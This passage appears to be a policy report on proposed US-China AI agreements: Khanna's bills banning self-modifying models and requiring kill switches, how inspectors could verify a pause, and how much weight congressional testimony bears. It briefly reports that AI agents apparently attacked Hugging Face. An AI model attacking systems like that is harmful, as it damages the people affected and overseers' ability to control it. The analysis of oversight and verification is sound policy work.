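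Khanna had become less hopeful about that treaty happening soon. He said a comprehensive one "will not happen tomorrow" with Trump in the White House, so he proposed quicker action in three areas.

The first was the internet. Khanna said AI was finding software flaws so fast that websites were going down almost daily, and he quoted Amodei's warning that an AI botnet, a network of hijacked computers, might be as little as six months from collapsing the internet. He wanted Xi to keep Chinese companies from automating cyberattacks. The second was biology. He wanted each country to restrict access to its own most advanced models so that nobody could use them to design a weapon. The third was AGI, which he said both countries had to stop "while we can".

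Limits on hacking and bioweapons are much easier to negotiate than an agreement to stop AGI. China depends on the internet and its people are vulnerable to disease, so Beijing gains from them even if it distrusts Washington. Both governments could also keep most of their AI industries as they are. To stop AGI, they would have to give up something that companies in both countries are openly trying to build.

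Khanna wanted America to stay ahead and also wanted a global pause. He said Congress could regulate and tax AI only if the best AI was American. That is compatible with a pause that applies to both America and China, but a pause in America alone would have to be short.

### The bills

Khanna's main bill, the Human Control Over AI Act, would start by regulating American companies. In late September he planned to introduce it, and shared a summary with CNBC. According to *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026), the bill would ban models that recursively improve themselves, or that change their own goals or shutdown controls, until federal safeguards existed and a new agency approved the activity. That agency would license the training and release of models, and independent auditors inside each frontier company would report to it. Employees who disabled a kill switch would face criminal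 penalties. Companies would need extensive liability insurance before releasing a model.

The bill would also have the administration seek enforceable agreements with China, but its ban would apparently not depend on one, so American companies might have to stop first. How much they would have to stop depends on the definition of recursive self-improvement. AI already writes most of the code at Anthropic and OpenAI, so a law that banned any use of AI in building better AI would halt ordinary programming there. A law that covered only AI working without people might not affect anything they do today. Khanna said he had based the bill on talks with AI safety nonprofits, including MIRI, rather than on what AI executives asked for.

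Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed permanently banning superintelligence. Lifting his ban would take a new act of Congress, whereas Khanna's would end when an agency was satisfied with the safeguards. A temporary ban is easier to defend if someone finds a reliable way to control such systems, but the agency could give in to companies that say China is about to overtake them.

Raja Krishnamoorthi's AGI Safety Act, which he was working on in June 2025, would allow AGI as long as it had human values and followed the laws that apply to people. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* quotes him as calling this "just common sense". It would be very hard to enforce, because nobody has a reliable test of an AI system's values. All three proposals are much stricter than those AP listed as leading candidates in Congress.

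### What a treaty would limit

Ahead of the September summit, the Center for American Progress argued that research on controlling AI needed time more than chips, energy or money, and that the US and Chinese governments could provide that time together. Khanna's principles offer one way to do this, but they omit a detail that determines what happens to the American lead.

If both countries stop where they are, America stays six months ahead for as long as the pause lasts, and Beijing would have to accept second place. If a treaty instead caps how capable models can be, China can legally keep working until it reaches the cap, and the lead disappears in about six months if American models are already there. If both countries halve their speed, America stays ahead by the same amount of progress, but China would take 12 months to cover it.

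Members of Congress would probably prefer the first version, and Beijing the second. Americans who mainly fear losing control of AI might also accept the second, because an opponent with equally capable AI below the dangerous level is safer than an uncontrolled system above it. Pottinger and others who see AI as an arms race would not accept the second version.

The principles also differ in how easily inspectors could check them.

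| Principle | What inspectors could check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Pause on recursive self-improvement | Whether companies let AI run research projects | Looks much like other use of AI |
| Pause on AGI | Size of training runs, and results of ability tests | No agreed definition of AGI |
| Kill switches | Regular shutdown drills | Useless once people have downloaded a model |
| Audits | Records, staff interviews and tests of models | Auditors see only what the company shows them |

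### How inspectors could check it

Inspectors would probably start with chips, because companies need many of them and few factories make the best ones. For American chips, governments could begin with sales records and the tracking software that Nvidia now requires some customers to use. Inspectors would need to count Huawei's chips separately at the factories, since the company ships more than half a million AI chips every six months.

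The next step would be to watch the data centers. A secret project with fewer chips would need longer to complete a training run of 10^26 operations, the FRONTIER Act's threshold. The table compares three sizes of project with China's total of about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. The lower power figure is for average AI chips, and the higher one is for equipment like that in Huawei's Horinger data center.

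| Hidden H100-equivalents | Share of China's total | Power needed | Time for a 10^26 run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.06% | 0.7 to 2 megawatts | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 0.6% | 7 to 21 megawatts | 9 to 10 months |
| 100,000 | 6% | 67 to 210 megawatts | 1 month |

Inspectors would therefore have a good chance of finding a project that could train a frontier model quickly, but they could easily miss one with 10,000 chips, which might fit inside a single large building. The threshold would also have to fall over time, because developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing power. If better methods cut the amount needed by two-thirds a year, after two years the 10,000 hidden chips could train an equally good model in about a month.

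Khanna suggested checks at data centers to tell whether companies were training a model or only running one. Inspectors could in principle do this without reading anyone's data, by measuring the traffic between machines. Training a large model keeps thousands of chips exchanging information almost constantly, while answering customers' questions involves many separate jobs.

But training is getting harder to distinguish from ordinary use. In trial-and-error training, a model produces huge numbers of answers before the developer adjusts it, and much of that work looks like ordinary use. AI agents doing research can also look like agents doing any other office work. Checks on chips would work much better against a large secret training run than against recursive self-improvement, which Khanna put first on his list. To check for recursive self-improvement, inspectors would have to be inside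 the companies, reading records and talking to researchers. Those visits would expose commercial and military secrets, and each government would suspect the other's inspectors of spying.

### What a violator could gain

Suppose both countries stop with America six months ahead, and one then continues in secret. How much that country gains depends on how fast its secret project works and how long it goes unnoticed. The table shows the results in months of progress at the pace before the stop, and assumes that the other country does stop.

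| Speed of the secret project | If China cheats: time to catch up | China's position after a year | If America cheats: lead after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the old pace | 24 months | 3 months behind | 9 months |
| The old pace | 6 months | 6 months ahead | 18 months |
| Three times the old pace, through automated research | 2 months | 30 months ahead | 42 months |

A small secret project would probably be slow. If inspectors found one after it had worked for a year at a quarter of the old pace, America would still be ahead and could restart with about seven times as much computing power. Chhabra told the Senate that China meaningfully lagged only in computing power, so limits on it, the easiest part of a treaty to check, would cover the resource a Chinese violator would most lack.

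Automated research changes this. In the last row, America has only two months to notice. A pause on recursive self-improvement would therefore have to begin before either country had a system that could triple the speed of research. Agreeing to one afterwards would be much riskier, because the first country to break it could win before anyone found out.

The last column shows why Beijing would also worry about cheating. America would start ahead and has far more chips, so if it cheated, it would gain at least as much progress as China would by cheating, and it would be harder to catch. Members who ask whether China would cheat rarely consider that Chinese officials have even more to lose if America does.

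If the treaty limited only training, both countries could keep building data centers during a long pause, and the one that had built the most would benefit most when the pause ended. That would probably be the US, unless investors refused to pay for chips that companies could not fully use.

### What happens when one side is suspicious

False alarms would be common even if nobody cheated. If inspectors visited 200 data centers every month and wrongly suspected cheating on one visit in a hundred, they would raise 24 false alarms a year. A treaty that either side could abandon at the first alarm would not last long. The country that raised the alarm would need a second check, perhaps another visit within a few days, before doing anything hard to undo.

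If China refused the visit, the US could restart its own training, tighten chip controls, or publish its evidence. It could restart quickly only if the companies had kept their chips and staff. Keeping them makes a pause safer for the US, but it also looks to China like preparation to cheat. If the US refused a visit, China would have fewer options. It could also restart training, but from behind, and it could restrict exports of minerals and parts. Either country might also consider sabotaging the other's data centers, which could turn a dispute about inspections into a war.

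These risks are a strong reason to start with something smaller than a binding pause. Inspectors could practice on a few data centers while both countries continued to develop AI, and learn how often they raised false alarms. Khanna's proposed working groups could do this, and they would have to succeed before a binding pause made sense.

### The objections to an agreement

Beijing's record is the most obvious objection. Margaret Brennan, who interviewed Khanna for CBS, pointed out that the FBI and two other American security agencies had accused Chinese companies of copying American AI on an industrial scale. She asked how he could expect such companies to cooperate. He answered with Ronald Reagan's rule for arms control, "trust and verify". Khanna's letters to the companies mentioned censorship, human rights abuses and support for China's military.

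A treaty between rivals can work where inspectors can check compliance. The United States and the Soviet Union limited missiles despite their deep distrust of each other, but missiles are easier to count than research projects. Washington and Beijing also distrust each other, and each sees the other as the problem, according to the headline of PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026).

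Brennan also cited Bloomberg's report that China was preparing to spend about $300 billion over five years on data centers run by state-owned companies. State control would help Beijing enforce a treaty, because the government could order those companies to comply, but it would also help Beijing hide a violation. The spending would average about $60 billion a year, less than a tenth of what the four largest American cloud and internet companies planned to invest in 2026, so it does not suggest that China expects to outbuild America soon.

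If Chan is right that Chinese policymakers are not trying to reach AGI, Beijing would give up little by agreeing to pause AGI development. It might still refuse, because a pause would prevent it from deciding to pursue AGI later and would give foreigners access to its data centers.

Open-weight models are a separate problem because neither a treaty nor a kill switch can control copies that people have already downloaded. Khanna said that Chinese models had far fewer safeguards against cyberattacks and that attackers were already using those models. American safety rules would not change that, so his opponents have a fair argument against rules that apply only in the US.

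One reason to want an agreement with China is that only Beijing can stop Chinese developers from releasing open models that give everyone a dangerous ability about six months after it first appears in an American model. A treaty could require both countries to test a model for hacking and biological abilities before anyone published its weights. The treaty would have to cover American open-weight models too, so it could conflict with the House committees' plan to build more of them.

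### Trump and the next Congress

Trump is the more immediate obstacle. According to AP, he has resisted anything that might hold the AI industry back because he considers it essential to competition with China and to the stock market. Under the Constitution, the president negotiates treaties and the Senate approves them by a two-thirds vote, so Congress can ask for an agreement but cannot make Trump sign one.

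Democratic Senator Maria Cantwell and 16 other senators urged Trump to negotiate a formal agreement with Xi on how the two countries develop, test and use frontier models, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*. Executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also called for a US-led global body to set safety standards. Dugan reports in *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails* that the administration dismissed such ideas.

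Democrats will control both chambers from January but will not have the votes to override a veto by themselves. Owen Daniels of Georgetown's CSET suggested to AP that Democrats fit their proposals to the legislative framework the White House published in March. That framework covers children, electricity prices, intellectual property, censorship and public education, and laws on those subjects would do little about AGI. Daniels also thought the party would have trouble satisfying both the White House and its own voters.

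Some Republicans have joined Democrats in proposing to slow AI down. In September an AP-NORC poll found that 64 percent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, and a Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 55 percent thought slowing it would be good. But the polls do not show how voters would feel about a slowdown if China refused to join, which is the choice Congress may face.

### The dialogue with Beijing

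The two governments have agreed to much less than a treaty. On 20 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Viviani, 2026, *US pitches new AI alert system to China*). After Trump met Xi later that week, Washington announced a channel for such incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the American name does not mean the talks will cover systems far more capable than people.

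The channel would be useful after an accident. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, an American company, were also American. If similar agents had broken into a Chinese bank, Beijing might have assumed that Washington ordered the attack. A quick warning from the American government, with details that Chinese engineers could check, might prevent retaliation. The channel would not slow either country down, and using it requires little trust between the two governments.

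The channel with Beijing would not limit what either country builds, and a government could choose not to report an embarrassing incident. OpenAI took about a week to discover that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, so Washington may not learn of an incident in time to report it. The channel would be more useful if American rules required companies to report incidents quickly.

The two governments were due to hold their next exchange by November. In early December, Khanna was still asking Xi to stop Chinese companies from automating cyberattacks, and he was no longer counting on a treaty while Trump was president.

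## How much weight can testimony bear?

Whether Congress should choose tighter chip controls, a crash program or a treaty depends partly on facts about Chinese AI that few members can check themselves. Most members rely on witnesses, whom committee chairs do not choose at random.

### How chairs choose witnesses

*How Are Politicians Informed?*, by Ban, Park and You, covers 755,540 witnesses who appeared at 74,082 hearings between 1960 and 2018. About 25 percent were federal officials, 17 percent came from businesses and their trade associations, and only 8 percent came from think tanks and universities.

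Other members of the majority can suggest witnesses, but the chair decides. When a hearing is not about a bill, committees invite relatively more officials and researchers, who can explain a problem. Once there is a bill, they turn more to unions, trade associations and membership groups, whose reactions help show whether it can pass. The same researchers write in *How Congress Gathers Information* (2025) that members choose witnesses who fit their political goals, which can distort what Congress learns.

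When the president's party does not control the House, the share of officials among witnesses at House legislative hearings falls by 2.6 percentage points, and the share of researchers rises by two points. The House majority and the president will belong to different parties from January 2027, so the House may hear slightly less from officials like Michael Kratsios and slightly more from think tanks. Officials have political incentives too, and Ban, Park and You (2022) argue that these affect how much information they give Congress and how useful it is.

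When the minority party chooses only one witness, a common view can look rare. In September 2025, Nicol Turner Lee was the only witness on Nancy Mace's panel to warn that a focus on beating China could push consumer protection aside, and the only one the Democrats had chosen. That she was one of three witnesses reflects how the parties divided the seats more than how many experts agree with her. The minority has the right to call more witnesses after a hearing has begun, but the committee would then probably have to add another day, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025).

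### Who testified about AGI and China

Six hearings between April 2025 and April 2026 dealt most directly with AGI or the American lead. The Science Committee held two, one on DeepSeek and one on the AI Action Plan. The Select Committee also held two, Senate Commerce held one on winning the race, and Mace held one. The table sorts their 18 witnesses by main employer at the time. The first column covers the Select Committee's June 2025 hearing and Mace's September 2025 hearing, whose official records list six witnesses in total.

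| Employer | June and September 2025 | All six hearings |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers | 1 | 3 |
| Chip companies | 0 | 1 |
| Other businesses and trade associations | 1 | 2 |
| Think tanks | 3 | 9 |
| Advocacy groups | 1 | 1 |
| Universities | 0 | 1 |
| Government | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 6 | 18 |

Think tanks supplied half of the witnesses, far above their historical share. This partly fits the pattern Ban and her colleagues found, since most of these hearings were not about a specific bill. But by that pattern, more officials should have testified too, and Kratsios was the only one. The sample is small, and including other hearings would change the totals. Jensen Huang's appearance in December 2026, for example, would add a second chip company.

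University researchers were more prominent at first. At least three of the 11 witnesses at the main AI hearings of 2023 were university scientists, compared with one of these 18. Dye, who studies when Congress turns to academics, predicts this kind of decline. Academics often study a subject before it becomes politically important, and think tanks and other groups produce their own analysis once Congress takes an interest.

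Only one or two of the 18 specialized in Chinese AI. Kyle Chan clearly did, and Gregory Allen of the think tank CSIS had written about China's AI strategy as early as 2019. Neither was on the panel in June 2025, when Raja Krishnamoorthi said China was making an all-out push to dominate AGI. The Select Committee heard Chan's contrary account ten months later.

### How much analysis do witnesses supply?

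Ban and her colleagues also measured how analytical the testimony was by counting words associated with reasoning and information in House transcripts from 1997 to 2016. Federal officials and researchers used the highest proportion of these words, and religious groups and unaffiliated citizens used the lowest. The gap between officials and citizens was small, about 32 words in an average testimony of 1,923.

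Maya Kornberg, then a doctoral student at Oxford, found a similarly high standard of language in 678 testimonies from 120 hearings in 2015 and 2016. She reported in Good Authority, a political science publication, that they averaged about 94 out of 100 on a scale of analytical language, compared with just under 93 for New York Times articles and around 19 for ordinary speech. Neither study tested whether the testimony was correct, so a witness who misreports a figure in formal, logical prose would score well on both measures.

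Kornberg also counted positive and negative words to see whether committees heard both sides. On average, 84 percent of the testimonies at a hearing were mainly positive, compared with 50 percent for an even split. She still thought most panels were fairly balanced, because at least some witnesses disagreed with the rest. In her interviews with 50 members, staff and witnesses, some members said that they relied on specialists at technical hearings and that hearings on value judgments, such as how many people should receive welfare, helped them understand opposing views.

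Lewallen, Theriault and Jones (2020) used a simpler test of balance in *The Issue Dynamics of Congressional Capacity*, which a hearing passes if one witness dissents. By that test, 69 percent of 21,830 hearings between 1971 and 2010 explored more than one side. The share was 81 percent for defense but 55 percent for banking and commerce, so the range of views Congress hears on a question may depend on which committee takes it up.

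Hearings in that study averaged 11 witnesses, while the six AI hearings averaged three, which leaves less room for disagreement. In January 2026, Matt Pottinger and other witnesses told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that America should not sell H200 chips to China. Kratsios defended the sales to a different committee the same day, so a member who attended only one of the hearings might not have heard both sides.

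Congress once had more help judging technical claims. Its Office of Technology Assessment studied new technologies and put committees in touch with scientists until a new Republican majority abolished it in 1995. Ban and her colleagues found that after it closed, the share of researchers among witnesses at the two House committees that had relied on it most fell by at least 24 percent relative to other House committees. One of the two was the Science Committee, which later held the hearing on DeepSeek.

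### Does testimony change laws?

Political scientists disagree about how often testimony affects legislation. *Advocacy, Information, and Policy Innovation* (2014) reports that publicly visible advocacy had "virtually no impact" on policy change. That result covers advocacy reported in print, but witnesses whom Congress asks for information might have more influence.

Bosley, Esterling and Park (2026), in *From Debate to Statute*, tried to trace that influence in one case, a 2017 bill on nuclear waste. They compared the bill before and after a hearing and used an AI model to match nine groups of changes with 112 statements. They found 96 pairs in which a statement was relevant to a change, and the model rated the influence as high in 14 of them. In one of the best matches, the speaker wanted to make sure temporary storage would not release the government from its duty to dispose of the waste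 permanently. The revised bill included a clause to that effect.

The researchers call this a proof of concept, and nobody has validated the AI model's scores. A match doesn't prove that the statement caused the change, because the speaker and the bill's authors may both have taken the idea from an earlier proposal. The paper also gives two names for the subcommittee that held the hearing. This matters because the case for influence is stronger if the members who heard the testimony were also revising the bill.

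A chair can also use testimony to support an existing bill. In June 2025 Mark Beall told the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party that smugglers had taken an estimated 100,000 advanced AI chips into China the year before. The committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, had already introduced the Chip Security Act, so Beall's figure could not have inspired the bill, though it may have helped it. According to the committee's transcript, Moolenaar mentioned the bill in his opening statement, before any witness had spoken.

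### What the witnesses stood to gain

Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it benefits when they cannot buy good chips. In *Questions for the Record*, his written answers to the Select Committee, Clark (2025) urged Congress to strengthen export controls and criticized the decision to license Nvidia's H20 chip for China. He also wanted to let agencies buy AI directly from developers and approve whole families of models instead of each new version. All 18 American intelligence agencies already used Anthropic's models, so easier purchasing would probably bring the company more business.

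Nvidia has the opposite interest in export controls because it sells the chips. Kinsey Fabrizio, whose trade association speaks for more than 1,200 technology companies, asked Mace's subcommittee for a ten-year pause on enforcing state AI laws. She also testified that the law was "clear" that processing content does not infringe copyright, according to the House Oversight Committee's record. Courts were still hearing lawsuits over whether AI companies could train models on copyrighted work.

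Think tanks depend on funders, whose interests are harder to see. House rules require nongovernment witnesses to disclose federal grants and foreign government money related to the hearing's subject, but not donations from American companies or individuals. A think tank might publish its donors anyway, and a member can ask who they are.

A witness's interest in a claim is a reason to check it, but does not show that it is false. Clark's estimate that DeepSeek's R1 models were about six months behind suited Anthropic's argument that America had a lead worth protecting. Epoch AI and the government's testers, who do not sell AI models, later measured broadly similar gaps.

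A statement that weakens a witness's own case usually deserves more trust. Clark acknowledged in his written answers that the R1 models were not capable enough to create materially new national security risks. Haley Stevens, a Michigan Democrat, had written in a question to him that American models like Claude "consistently refuse" dangerous requests about biological weapons. Anthropic had tested this with 24 expert-level questions that specialists considered concerning. The updated R1 refused four, while two Claude 4 models refused 13 and 12, or about half. Clark's numbers support his claim that R1 had weaker safeguards, but they contradict Stevens's premise.

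### Checking one number

A reader can check a figure in testimony by tracing it back through its sources to the person who measured or estimated it, then comparing the wording and the date. For example, Clark gave one figure in two ways in his written answers. He first wrote that Chinese labs needed "up to four times more computing power" to match American ones. Later in the same document, he wrote that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had admitted "earlier this year" to a "4x compute disadvantage".

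If DeepSeek needs four times as much computing power for the same result, it is using its chips less efficiently. That is different from a fourfold disadvantage in compute, which sounds as if DeepSeek has a quarter as many chips.

Clark linked the first version to a January 2025 article in MIT Technology Review and the second to an interview that ChinaTalk had translated. Both trace back to an interview Liang gave to the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024. Liang estimated that the best Chinese developers needed twice as much computing power because their model designs and training methods were less efficient, and twice as much again because they learned less from the same data, for a total of four times as much.

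Liang was therefore estimating the efficiency of Chinese developers generally. His estimate supports the fourfold figure in Clark's first version but does not support the second version. Clark's first version also implied that a shortage of chips caused the gap, which Liang's estimate does not show. The cause matters for export controls because a company with too few chips needs to get more of them, but it can improve inefficient methods without importing anything.

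The estimate was also 14 months old when Clark submitted his answers in September 2025. DeepSeek had since released R1, which became famous partly because the company seemed to need so little computing power. In late 2026, Chinese models were only slightly behind US models, even though China had far fewer chips. This suggests that Chinese developers have become more efficient since Liang's estimate, though distillation and rented chips may also have helped.

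Clark's broader argument still holds. In the same interview, Liang said the chip embargo was DeepSeek's main problem, and that remark is better evidence for export controls than the fourfold figure.

Tracing sources also shows when several witnesses are repeating one claim. Samuel Hammond cited Clark's forecast of transformative AI in his testimony, so a member who heard both men heard the same forecast twice.

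### What the public record leaves out

The strongest evidence about China's AI program, if it exists, may be classified. Two House chairmen praised export controls after a classified briefing in April 2026. Some future evidence may also be secret, because Beall asked Congress to create a classified program to test whether AI systems could escape human control or be turned into weapons. Secrecy would make sense for tests involving weapons, but outside researchers could not check the results.

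Informal meetings also leave gaps in the record, because the public often learns about them only through the press. At the House roundtable in April 2026, Robert Atkinson, who founded the technology think tank ITIF, said of AI, "I don't think it's going to kill us," but urged the government to fund safety research seriously. AP's report does not include his reasons for doubting that AI will kill us.

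Even the record of an open hearing can be incomplete. Clark's published answers, dated 11 weeks after the Select Committee's June 2025 hearing, include replies to Seth Moulton and Haley Stevens but not to Jill Tokuda, who had asked for written replies about the danger of China or Russia losing control of an AI system.

The 18 witnesses also included no one from a Chinese company, so members heard about Chinese developers' plans mostly from their American competitors and from think tanks in Washington. Krishnamoorthi said at the same hearing that he had written to Ren Zhengfei, the head of Huawei, calling on him to appear before the committee.
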